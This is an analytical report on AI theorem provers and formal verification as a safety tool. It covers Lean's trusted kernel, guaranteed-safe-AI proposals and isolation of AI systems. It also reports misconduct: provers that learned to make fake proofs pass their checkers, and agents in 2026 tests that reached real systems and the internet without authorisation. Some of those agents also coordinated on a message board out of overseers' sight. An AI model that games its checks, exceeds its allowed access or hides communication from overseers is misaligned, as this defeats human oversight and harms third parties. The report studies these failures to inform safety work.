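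Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner company. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* covers a fourth case, which the first review missed.

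None of these agents is known to have been working on mathematics. They were doing cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning research, except in the disguised-credential case, where OpenAI says only that the model had been asked to solve a problem. This matters because an agent in a cybersecurity exercise has been told to break into computers, unlike one asked to prove a theorem. The companies had also switched off some of their usual safeguards for the cybersecurity tests.

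Mathematical work may still be unsafe. Anthropic looked for incidents only in cybersecurity tests, so its review could not have found any in mathematics. The rate it found was also low, about one run in 23,500. If mathematical projects went wrong at that rate, a few dozen would probably produce no incidents.

One cause of the Hugging Face incident, agents persisting with tasks they couldn't solve, could easily arise in mathematics. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A theorem prover gets impossible tasks all the time, since a conjecture may be false, unprovable or wrongly formalised, and this may not be apparent to the prover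 or its operators.

### What training against a checker rewards

Developers train many theorem provers by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of proofs, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Lean is attractive as the checker because it can check proofs without human help. But the model is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts, so if the checker has an error, training rewards the model for exploiting it.

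A loophole can quickly come to account for most of a model's attempts, even if the model seldom finds it at first. As a simplified example, suppose 1% of attempts use a trick that the checker always accepts, and the other 99% are honest attempts that succeed 30% of the time. If each round of training weights the two approaches by their success rates, the odds of the model using the trick grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round. After four rounds the model uses the trick in more than half its attempts, and after eight in more than 99%.

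Around the 80th step of training LongCat-Flash-Prover, the share of proofs that passed the check rose sharply. Wang and colleagues found that the model had learned to add commands and definitions that made fake proofs pass. Their program confirmed that each file compiled and that the target theorem had not changed, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. They wrote a stricter check, resumed training from step 80, and then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 problems.

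| Proofs accepted, out of 1,024 | Model that had learned to cheat | Model trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Stricter check also passes | 286 | 499 |

The cheating model looked almost perfect by the old standard, but 71% of the proofs that met that standard failed the stricter check. It also ended up worse at real mathematics than the other model, presumably because cheating reduced the need to learn it. The stricter check did not eliminate the problem, since 29% of the other model's apparently successful proofs also failed that check.

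An earlier case involved a bug in Lean itself. The command `apply?` searches the library for useful theorems, and a proof that still contains it is unfinished. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the command could report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. At least three of the proofs published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, including two supposed solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller version of the model, but not the larger one, may have learned to exploit the bug during training, which would explain why the smaller one did better on some problems about the sizes of sets.

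The official procedure for untrusted proofs would probably have caught most of these fakes, since they exploited checks around the kernel. But training involves so many attempts that developers want a fast check. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, takes its reward from a server that compiles each proof and reports errors and placeholders. That is close to the weakest check in Lean's official guidance, a check meant for honest authors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest possible verification in the reward. If developers apply the strict check only to the final proofs, they will release no false theorems, but they may already have trained the system to cheat.

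Training can reward errors in the formal statement too. Wang and colleagues also trained their model to translate problems into Lean. Lean checked that each translation was well formed, and an AI judge decided whether it kept the original meaning. They evaluated the finished model with the same two checks, and it scored 100% on two of seven sets of problems when it could use Lean's feedback. A model could get that score by learning to write faithful statements or by learning which errors the judge misses.

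A habit of cheating may also spread beyond the task that taught it. OpenAI examined one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It found that agents searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behavior. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the cybersecurity tests. If the same can happen with a prover, an error in a proof checker is a problem for the fifth premise as well as the second.

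### Whether AI systems try to cheat in Lean

People who know Lean well disagree about how real this danger is. De Moura says that AI systems sometimes try to cheat. Breitner, who has seen no agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to, calls the worry "theoretical" and dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts.

The two claims are compatible if one is about the checks that developers build on top of Lean and the other is about Lean's kernel. There is good evidence that provers learn to get round those checks, as LongCat-Flash-Prover did, but there is no public case of an AI system using a kernel bug on its own initiative to pass off a false theorem. The Collatz "disproof" does not count. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used it cheekily to help launch his company, which has its own verified proof checker.

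DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a bug in Lean without being asked to, but it may not have been trying to cheat. Jason Rute pointed out on the Lean community's forum in May 2025 that nobody outside the company had seen the model's reasoning, and that the model may have treated the faulty step as legitimate. Whether it was trying to cheat doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot for predicting what the system will do next, because a model that misunderstands a command is much less worrying than one that looks for weaknesses in whatever is checking it.

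*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code for Mathlib. Max has staked $256 that within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes Comparator and takes Lean experts at least 48 hours to expose. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He also says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by looking for them, or found some because a model in training had exploited them. If some were found that way, Breitner's claim would need a correction.

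Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat, but he bets that people will catch them within two days. An attack has to get through a proof export, and experts can safely examine that file in many ways. The two made their bet before Lean had a verified kernel. Con-leche has since strengthened Thomas's side on kernel bugs. But Max also wins if the proof is valid and its statement is subtly wrong, and no kernel can prevent that.

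Training might produce a model that has learned to get fake proofs past the kernel and the AI systems that monitor it. Such a model would have had a lot of practice at deception, and it could probably deceive many people too.

### What isolation would have to achieve

Defenders of the safety argument can reply that none of this matters if the system is properly isolated. Operators would run it on computers disconnected from everything else, let out only a proof export and check that file on a different machine. Even a hostile system would then have no way to act.

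This reply is correct if the isolation holds, and it is the best defence of the fifth premise. But it replaces a claim about proofs with a claim about computer security, for which there is no small trusted checker. The incidents of 2026 show what the security claim requires.

Operators have to test that the system is isolated. Anthropic and its partner mistakenly believed the test machines were offline. Anthropic now says careful checks of every route to the internet before the tests, and live monitoring during them, would have helped reveal the error sooner.

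The system must also have no access to services that connect to the outside. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be offline, but they could install software through an internal service that was online, and they used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. A prover needs little besides Lean and Mathlib, so its operators can install everything in advance and then disconnect the machine.

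Isolation has to start with training. The first message that OpenAI traced on the improvised board dates from 12 May, during a training run, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers who isolate a system only after training it are too late to contain anything it did before then.

The barriers also have to be strong enough for the particular system they contain. A software sandbox that had stopped earlier models held the unit distance model for only an hour. For a general-purpose model that can find unknown security flaws, physically separate machines are much safer than a sandbox on a shared network. A prover trained only on mathematics would be easier to contain because its training would have included nothing about the software around it, although it could learn some of this if its operators let it write and run programs.

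Isolation also depends on the people who work with the system. Engineers who log in to fix a fault may connect the machine to others, and anyone who reads the system's notes receives output that no kernel has checked. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote updates for their human colleagues throughout. Operators who wanted to rely on isolation would have to give up such updates or treat them as untrusted.

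Finally, someone has to notice when the isolation fails. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the company uncovered the full extent only after an alert on 19 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April, and it found them in late July. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

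A team of agents is harder to isolate and monitor than a single agent. The Fermat project failed until its agents had a shared place to plan and exchange results, so agents fully separated from one another would probably have failed too. Operators could run a private copy of such a platform inside the isolated network, but they would then be deliberately giving the agents a message board, and people would have to monitor what the agents used it for.

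## Extending the guarantee to software and the physical world

The theorems so far have been about numbers, groups and graphs, but people also want guarantees about machines, such as that no outsider can break into a computer or that a drone will never hit anyone. Engineers can describe a program or a drone in mathematics, and the kernel of a proof assistant can check theorems about that description. Whether such a theorem holds for the machine itself depends on how closely the machine matches its description.

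### From a theorem about a program to a running machine

Suppose a programmer writes a function that averages two whole numbers, a and b, by adding them, halving the sum and rounding down. Its specification, a formal statement of what the function should do, could be that the result m always satisfies 2m ≤ a + b < 2m + 2. This is easy to prove in Lean, whose natural numbers have no upper limit.

Now suppose the function runs on a chip that stores each number in eight bits, so the largest it can store is 255. The sum of 200 and 100 is 300, which wraps round to 44, and the function returns 22 instead of 150. The theorem is still true, but it is about a function on numbers of any size, and the chip runs a different function. If the programmer tried to prove the theorem for eight-bit arithmetic, the attempt would fail and expose the error.

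Arithmetic is only one place where a running program can differ from what people think they have proved:

| What has to be right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The specification covers everything users need | A sorting program returns an empty list, which meets the requirement that the output be in increasing order |
| The mathematical model of the programming language is accurate | Numbers wrap round in the program but not in the proof |
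| The compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, preserves its meaning | An optimisation removes a step that the proof relied on |
| The runtime works correctly | The runtime sets aside too little memory |
| The hardware carries out the instructions | A chip contains a part that is not in its design |

Tegmark and Omohundro cite a hardware attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would remain valid, because the capacitor isn't in the design.

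A program written in Lean is already a mathematical function, so it needs little modelling, but code in other languages has to be translated. Slides from Lean describe Anneal, a tool that a team at Google is building to prove properties of Rust programs. Rust lets programmers mark some code as "unsafe", which switches off some of the language's protections, and such code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Where Anneal cannot analyse an unsafe operation, developers state as an axiom what the operation requires and what it does. If that axiom is wrong, the program can be faulty even though the proof is valid.

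A model can also leave out something that matters. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of encryption code whose running time depends slightly on the secret key. Every output is correct, but an attacker who measures the delays can learn about the key. A proof that covers only the program's outputs cannot rule out this leak, so the model has to include timing.

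For a long time, such proofs took too much work for most programmers. The team that built seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) argues that AI can take over much of this work, because once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like. A Microsoft engineer who works on proofs for the company's cryptographic library said that his team was verifying code faster than it could write it.

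### What the lean-zip proof guaranteed

Programs everywhere use the library zlib to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. De Moura reports that Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. In simplified notation, the main theorem of this library, lean-zip, is:

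decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

This holds for every compression level and every piece of data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.07 gigabytes. There are about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion possible inputs, so testing could not cover them all. If the program behaves as its Lean definition does, compressing and then decompressing any of them will return the original data.

The size limit is a by-product of the proof. Lean requires a proof that a function eventually stops, and one way to provide it is to give the function a fixed maximum number of steps. Claude chose a maximum that was enough for data below the size limit. The program may handle larger files correctly, but the theorem does not cover them.

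The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, as long as the decompressor did the same. It would hold, too, if both halves used the same wrong format, so that no other program could read the results. The evidence against these failures comes from zlib's tests. The theorem does not cover compressed data from elsewhere, such as a damaged download or a file made by an attacker. Lean's logic places no limit on memory, so the theorem cannot rule out that a real computer will run out of it.

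### What testing found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it fails. kirancodes had Claude do the work, after removing the theorems and documentation in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 hostile files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

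One fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser reads the list of contents in a ZIP file, which gives the size of each item. It requested that much memory without checking the size against that of the file, so a 156-byte file that listed several billion gigabytes of contents crashed the program.

The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24, calculated in 64 bits. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, much as 300 became 44 in eight bits. The program could then write far past the end of a 23-byte space. Attackers use this kind of error to take over programs. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. According to Lean's release notes, the version of 14 April fixed the error, and such an impossible request now produces an out-of-memory error.

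Claude found no memory errors in the compression and decompression code. This is encouraging, but only indirect evidence for the theorem. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs with no theorems proved about them, and the fuzzers mainly checked for crashes, not for files that came back altered. kirancodes recalls a closer precedent, the C compiler CompCert. When researchers tested it in 2011, they found errors in its unproved front end but none in the optimisation stages its developers had proved correct.

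Neither fault was in code that a theorem covered, although the title of the post suggests that Lean's proof had failed. But people run the whole program, and an attacker can choose which part to target. A tiny file could have crashed a server run by anyone who took "verified" to mean the whole library.

### Asking an untrusted AI for safety proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to supply proofs like this for almost everything it makes. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a computer checks a program's proof before running the program. People decide on the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. The AI may not write the checker. (Claude's work on con-leche broke this last rule.)

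They also want hardware that won't run anything without a proof. In their example, terrorists ask an AI to design a deadly virus. The design software would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. If that safeguard failed, DNA synthesis machines would need a proof before they could make the virus, and drones would need one before they could take off to spread it.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. This is true of a finite formal description, because in principle someone could check every state. But a computer with a gigabyte of memory has more states than anyone could check, so a proof might exist and still be far too long to find. The argument also applies only to the description, which the real computer may not match.

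*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) generalizes the idea into a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A water tank shows how the parts fit together. The tank is 10 metres deep, and a pump raises the water by at most 0.5 metres a minute. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and turns the pump on if the reading is 9 metres or less, and off otherwise. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. After a reading of 9 metres or less, the water can rise to at most 9.5 metres before the next reading. After a higher reading, the pump is off and the water cannot rise. A tank that starts below 9.5 metres therefore never rises above that level,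 and a proof checker can confirm every step.

Real systems need more complicated proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns each state of a system a number that keeps falling over time, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists, the system must settle down. Nobody could write one by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI might learn one, and a small trusted program could then check it.

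### Whether the model matches the world

If the tank's sensor sticks at 8 metres, the pump never stops and the tank overflows. The theorem is still valid, because it applies only to a tank with a working sensor.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this the main objection to the approach. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to guarantee that its landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Even perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

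Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

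AI has become far better at finding proofs since Dickson wrote. This does not answer the objection, because a better prover working from the same model can only derive more of that model's consequences.

Dickson also asks how people would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A laboratory might have a valid proof about the design of its DNA synthesiser but no practical way to confirm that every wire follows the design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive, continuous physical inspection. Ammann lists the same problem as an open research question.

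### Physical assumptions in a Lean proof

A proof about nature has to start from assumptions, but Lean can make people write them down. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, does this for a celebrated result in theoretical physics. Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a relative of Yang–Mills theory that has an additional symmetry. Physicists trust their solution because several independent calculations agree with it. Proving it from first principles would first require a rigorous construction of the theory, which Douglas considered out of reach in July. (OpenAI's proof in October was about pure Yang–Mills theory, not this relative.)

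Douglas wrote down eight physical postulates, H0 to H7. One is that the theory looks the same after certain relabelings of charges as electric or magnetic. For the simplest version of the theory, Lean checked that a solution exists and that any solution satisfying the postulates agrees with Seiberg and Witten's, apart from the choice of which charges to call electric.

The paper's title calls all the assumptions axioms, but in Lean the physical ones are hypotheses in the theorem's statement, as "p and q" was in the two-line theorem that opened the discussion of Lean. The only Lean axioms Douglas declared are pieces of textbook mathematics that he had not proved formally, five of them for the simplest case. Lean's command for listing axioms therefore shows this mathematics but not the physical assumptions. People have to read the theorem's statement to find out what it assumes about nature.

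The postulates were hard to write correctly, even though physicists have used them for decades. One requires certain corrections to form a series, but an early version let the coefficients be almost any functions, so every theory satisfied it. (Similarly, every curve has the form y = c(x)·x for x above 0 if c can be any function, because c(x) can be y/x.) Douglas had to add a condition that restricted the coefficients. Another postulate, about symmetry, was too strict. Following a common textbook phrase, it required a transformation that returns everything to its starting point after exactly four applications, but the actual transformation takes only two. No theory of the simplest kind could satisfy that version, so a theorem that assumed it would have been vacuous.

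Douglas also ran 278 numerical checks, mostly of the mathematics, to at least 30 digits. These cannot catch every error. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 such checks before an AI reviewer found three gaps in it.

The finished theorem shows that if a theory satisfies the postulates, and the borrowed mathematics is correct, then the theory behaves at low energies as Seiberg and Witten described. It does not show that anything in nature satisfies the postulates, and nobody has observed the additional symmetry.

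Douglas recommends the method for physics written by AI, where the typical error is an invented assumption rather than a mistake in algebra. The AI must state every assumption formally, but it can still choose a false one. Asked to prove that the water tank never overflows, it could assume that the pump adds at most 0.1 metres a minute, and the proof would be valid even if the pump adds more. Someone would have to measure the pump to find the error.

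### Defining harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would have to define which outcomes are harmful. This is easy for the tank, but "causes no harm" has no accepted formal definition. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, so a rule that permits only genuine photographs would not prevent the harm.

Formal definitions of safety tend to replace harm with something simpler. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. An AI that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would be safe by this definition, but the standard is still demanding. They prove that, under their definitions, an AI cannot be safe, be trusted to be safe, and always match or exceed human ability all at once.

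A specification also involves value judgments, such as how much risk a medical device may pose to one patient in order to help another. De Moura accepts that mathematics cannot settle these judgments, but points out that a public specification at least lets people see and challenge them.

### Modest claims and cautious models

Tegmark and Omohundro invited Dickson's criticism by writing of designs that are "provably safe for humans", but many of the proposals are narrower. One reader pointed out in a reply to Dickson that the advocates' examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

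Narrow claims like these are much easier to prove. To show that a synthesiser's software refuses every sequence on a list, engineers only have to reason about how it compares strings of letters, without simulating a human body. Such a machine would be useful, but a simple version would be easy to get around. A sequence of 200 letters has 600 variants that differ from it in one letter, and an exact comparison would miss all of them. If the specification also covered near matches, an attacker could still order short pieces and join them. The engineers could extend the specification again, but they would need knowledge of biology to decide which sequences to block.

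Computer security has the same difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the break-in would not violate the specification.

Advocates also propose conservative models, which make cautious assumptions about anything people don't know exactly. Suppose the tank's pump might raise the water by up to 0.8 metres a minute, and the sensor might be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. A reading of 9 metres then means a true level of at most 9.1, which can rise to at most 9.9 before the next reading. The tank is still safe, and the theorem now covers every pump and sensor within these limits.

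The limits must be wide enough to cover how the real tank behaves but narrow enough for a proof to exist. If the pump might add a metre a minute, the water could reach 10.1 metres and the proof would fail. A drone meant to fly among people would probably have to stay on the ground if its model allowed for everything they might do. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system as it runs, so that a simpler backup controller can take over if the surroundings stop behaving as the model predicts.

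The best-supported reply is to start with digital systems. People designed the rules these systems follow, so models of them can be much more accurate than models of a virus or a crowd. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This was strong evidence that the components resisted hacking, but nobody had proved that the helicopter would not crash.

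*Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety. It adds that anyone who built only verified software would lose out to competitors who used generally capable AI.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas described so far in this report. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023), the programme's first director, set out the beliefs behind it, including that people would eventually be able to model all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. Under the original plan of early 2024, powerful AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its proposals. ARIA hoped to demonstrate this in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and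 so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Because of progress in AI, Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

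ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA had originally assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but concluded that this was wrong. In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on general tools for AI-written models and proofs, and on cybersecurity. Some earlier projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

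In its latest call for proposals, ARIA asks for security software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs, with the assumptions clearly stated. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each product. These attacks should be a good test because the attackers can also target parts that the proofs don't cover. ARIA has not yet announced who won funding in the previous call.

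By changing its plan, the programme has conceded much of Dickson's case for the near future and moved to the area where proofs have worked best. But Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, which proofs were supposed to make unimportant. The programme aims to have AI help people write the world models and specifications as well as the proofs, but a kernel can check only the proofs.

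## What a safely restricted prover could be used for

Restrictions make a system safer by taking away things it could do, some of them useful. Yudkowsky's dialogue about a boxed theorem prover ends with a design that lets out only a verifier's yes or no on a theorem people chose. Bob, one of the speakers, accepts that this design might be safe but says it is "now useless".

Alice objects that people could ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and that the system might advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers from the experience of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers hardly ever knew exactly which theorem they needed without also knowing whether it was true, and when they did, the uncertainty lasted "maybe 7 days at a time". Most of their work was thinking up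 theorems, not proving them. Alice's machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead.

Some pure mathematicians have had similar experiences. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks a theorem from an old, unpublished paper as his second-best result, although it is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A prover could have saved him from writing the few pages of proof, but only after he had found the right definitions.

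### What each extra freedom buys

Alice's last suggestion is to let the AI propose theorems as well, which would reopen the rich output channel that worries Bob. Each change that makes the system more useful gives it more of the intellectual work, and therefore more choice over what people read.

| What operators let out | Example | What people gain |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one theorem | Is the Riemann hypothesis provable? | Certainty about something most mathematicians already believed |
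| Verdicts on several rival statements | Which of five versions of a conjecture are provable? | Researchers learn which version to build on |
| The full proof | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Methods that may solve other problems |
| An explanation as well | An account of why the hypothesis is true | Understanding, if the account is honest |
| New definitions and theorems | A mathematical framework for designing AI systems | Help with the work that Bob considers hardest |

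Bob's objection is strong if nearly all the value for AI safety is in the last row, but a good deal of value in the first three would weaken it. Where the value lies is a factual question about how research goes, and some evidence on it emerged in 2026.

### What the Riemann proof changed

In November Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem that Alice had wanted to ask about. People concerned with AI safety then argued about Claude's abilities rather than anything the theorem implies, so Bob was right about this example.

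Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that for three decades people had named this problem as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the news to a private company's announcement of a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process may soon produce uranium that is.

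In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that AI is advancing very fast but draws a more hopeful conclusion. AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world, and Claude worked on the problem for long periods without making trouble. A similar system might therefore work through the billions of features inside a neural network and help make AI safe. A reader replied that this depends on whether a lasting solution to AI alignment exists. If it doesn't, the proof shows only that AI has become more capable.

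Snider's evidence of good behaviour is weak, since it rests partly on the absence of news that Claude had broken into a computer. The two problems also differ, because the Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement and a mechanical test for success, while nobody has written down a theorem whose proof would make AI safe.

The proof also showed that people may gain little from receiving more than a verdict. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says its 17 million lines were probably more Lean code than people had ever written. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something nobody can understand or learn from should not count as a proof.

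For the first few days, most readers got little more from the full proof than they would have from a single bit. But Rubinstein's guide and the much shorter second proof could not have been written without the text of the first. McBurnett also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants mathematicians to put less weight on being the first to prove a theorem and more on finding its right proof, work that is impossible if operators destroy every proof.

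### A theorem that alignment researchers were waiting for

The best evidence against Bob comes from a much less famous problem. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent's latents must be a function of the other's. This matters for AI safety because people want to instruct AI systems in terms of their own concepts, which the systems may not share.

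Suppose someone secretly picks a red or a blue box, with equal probability, and two players each draw a card from it. Each card has the colour of its box and a random number. Once you know the colour of the box, seeing one player's card doesn't help you predict the other's. You can also work out the colour from either card alone. A variable with both properties, like the colour here, is a deterministic natural latent.

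Now suppose a referee writes a note with the colour of the box and the result of an unrelated coin toss. If you have the note, seeing one card still gives you no more information about the other. Once you have seen one card, seeing the other adds nothing to what you know about the note. But you can't reconstruct the whole note from the cards, because neither reveals the coin toss. The note is a stochastic natural latent. In *Natural Latents*, the post that accompanied their paper, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they found stochastic latents easier to look for in data, but that deterministic ones guarantee more cleanly that concepts will translate.

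In the card game, ignoring the coin toss turns the note into a deterministic latent. A similar step always works when the conditions hold exactly, but real data satisfy them only approximately, as if the printer sometimes put the wrong colour on a card. The open question was whether a nearly perfect stochastic latent guarantees a nearly perfect deterministic one.

The theorem makes "nearly" precise by adding up three errors, measured in bits. For both kinds of latent, one error is the information that the two observations still share once you know the latent. For a stochastic latent, the other two are how much each observation adds to what the other reveals about the latent. For a deterministic latent, they are how uncertain the latent remains after you see each observation on its own. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that whenever two observations have a latent with total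 stochastic error e, some function of the observations has a total deterministic error of at most C × e.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. Four months later they announced their own proof, with a constant of about 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of that time on the problem and wrote that it had been holding up their other work. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe working through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw, which nobody could repair.

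In August 2026, after a month of experiments with AI systems, Lorell published a proof in Lean with C = 1,771. Another contributor used Claude Fable to lower the constant to 698, and further work brought it to 96. A contributor then reported that the best possible value is at least 1.948, which is higher than the roughly 1.838 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested.

In the card game, the two cards share about one bit of information, the colour. A "latent" that is always blank leaves that bit unexplained and has no other error, so its total error is about one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees something better than a blank only if C × e is less than 1. With C = 1,771, the stochastic error e has to be below about 0.0006 bits, but with C = 96 it can be as high as 0.01.

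### How far this answers the objection

Researchers in AI safety knew exactly which theorem they wanted but had been stuck on it for months. Learning whether it was true, without seeing a proof, would have helped them a lot, because they planned to switch almost entirely to deterministic latents once they knew it was. They could also have found a good constant by asking whether the theorem held for C = 10, then C = 5, and so on.

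The statement was also easy to protect against a dishonest prover. Someone else had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell's proof appeared. A little Lean code connected that version to Lorell's, and Comparator accepted the result, so this person did not have to trust anything an AI had written.

Other parts of the story favour Bob. One contributor who had put a lot of computing into the problem doubted that it was especially important to the wider research programme. People also kept changing the question. One researcher wanted a version in which the deterministic latent had to leave no more shared information unexplained than the stochastic one did, with C limiting only the other two errors. Claude Opus 5 showed that this version was false. Its counterexample uses two coins that usually agree, and a stochastic latent that reports the first coin one time in a hundred and is otherwise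 blank. A deterministic latent can't be blank, because it would then explain less than the stochastic one. Any other function of the coins has at least a hundred times the stochastic latent's remaining error, and this ratio grows without limit as the reports become rarer.

A system that gives only verdicts could have refuted this version if someone had asked about its negation. Claude also explained why the version failed and proposed another that might be true. That was useful, but Bob would not allow a system to suggest statements.

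People made mistakes about the statements too. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations and was satisfied after reading the formal statement, but then noticed that it covered only latents you can work out from all the observations but one, whereas the intended ones can be worked out from any single observation. (With two observations there is no difference.) A later version covers both kinds. The constant 698 caused a smaller confusion, because at first it belonged to a separate result while the project's main theorems still had 1,771.

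Alignment research may also produce more precise questions now than MIRI's research did. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) reports that the Alignment Research Center's work on estimating how often an AI system will fail catastrophically has produced many concrete technical problems to solve. Solving them has clarified the larger picture, which has led to further technical progress. If this is typical, Bob separates thinking up theorems from proving them too sharply, because a quick answer to one question helps researchers find the next.

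### Theorems that are useful even if nobody reads the proof

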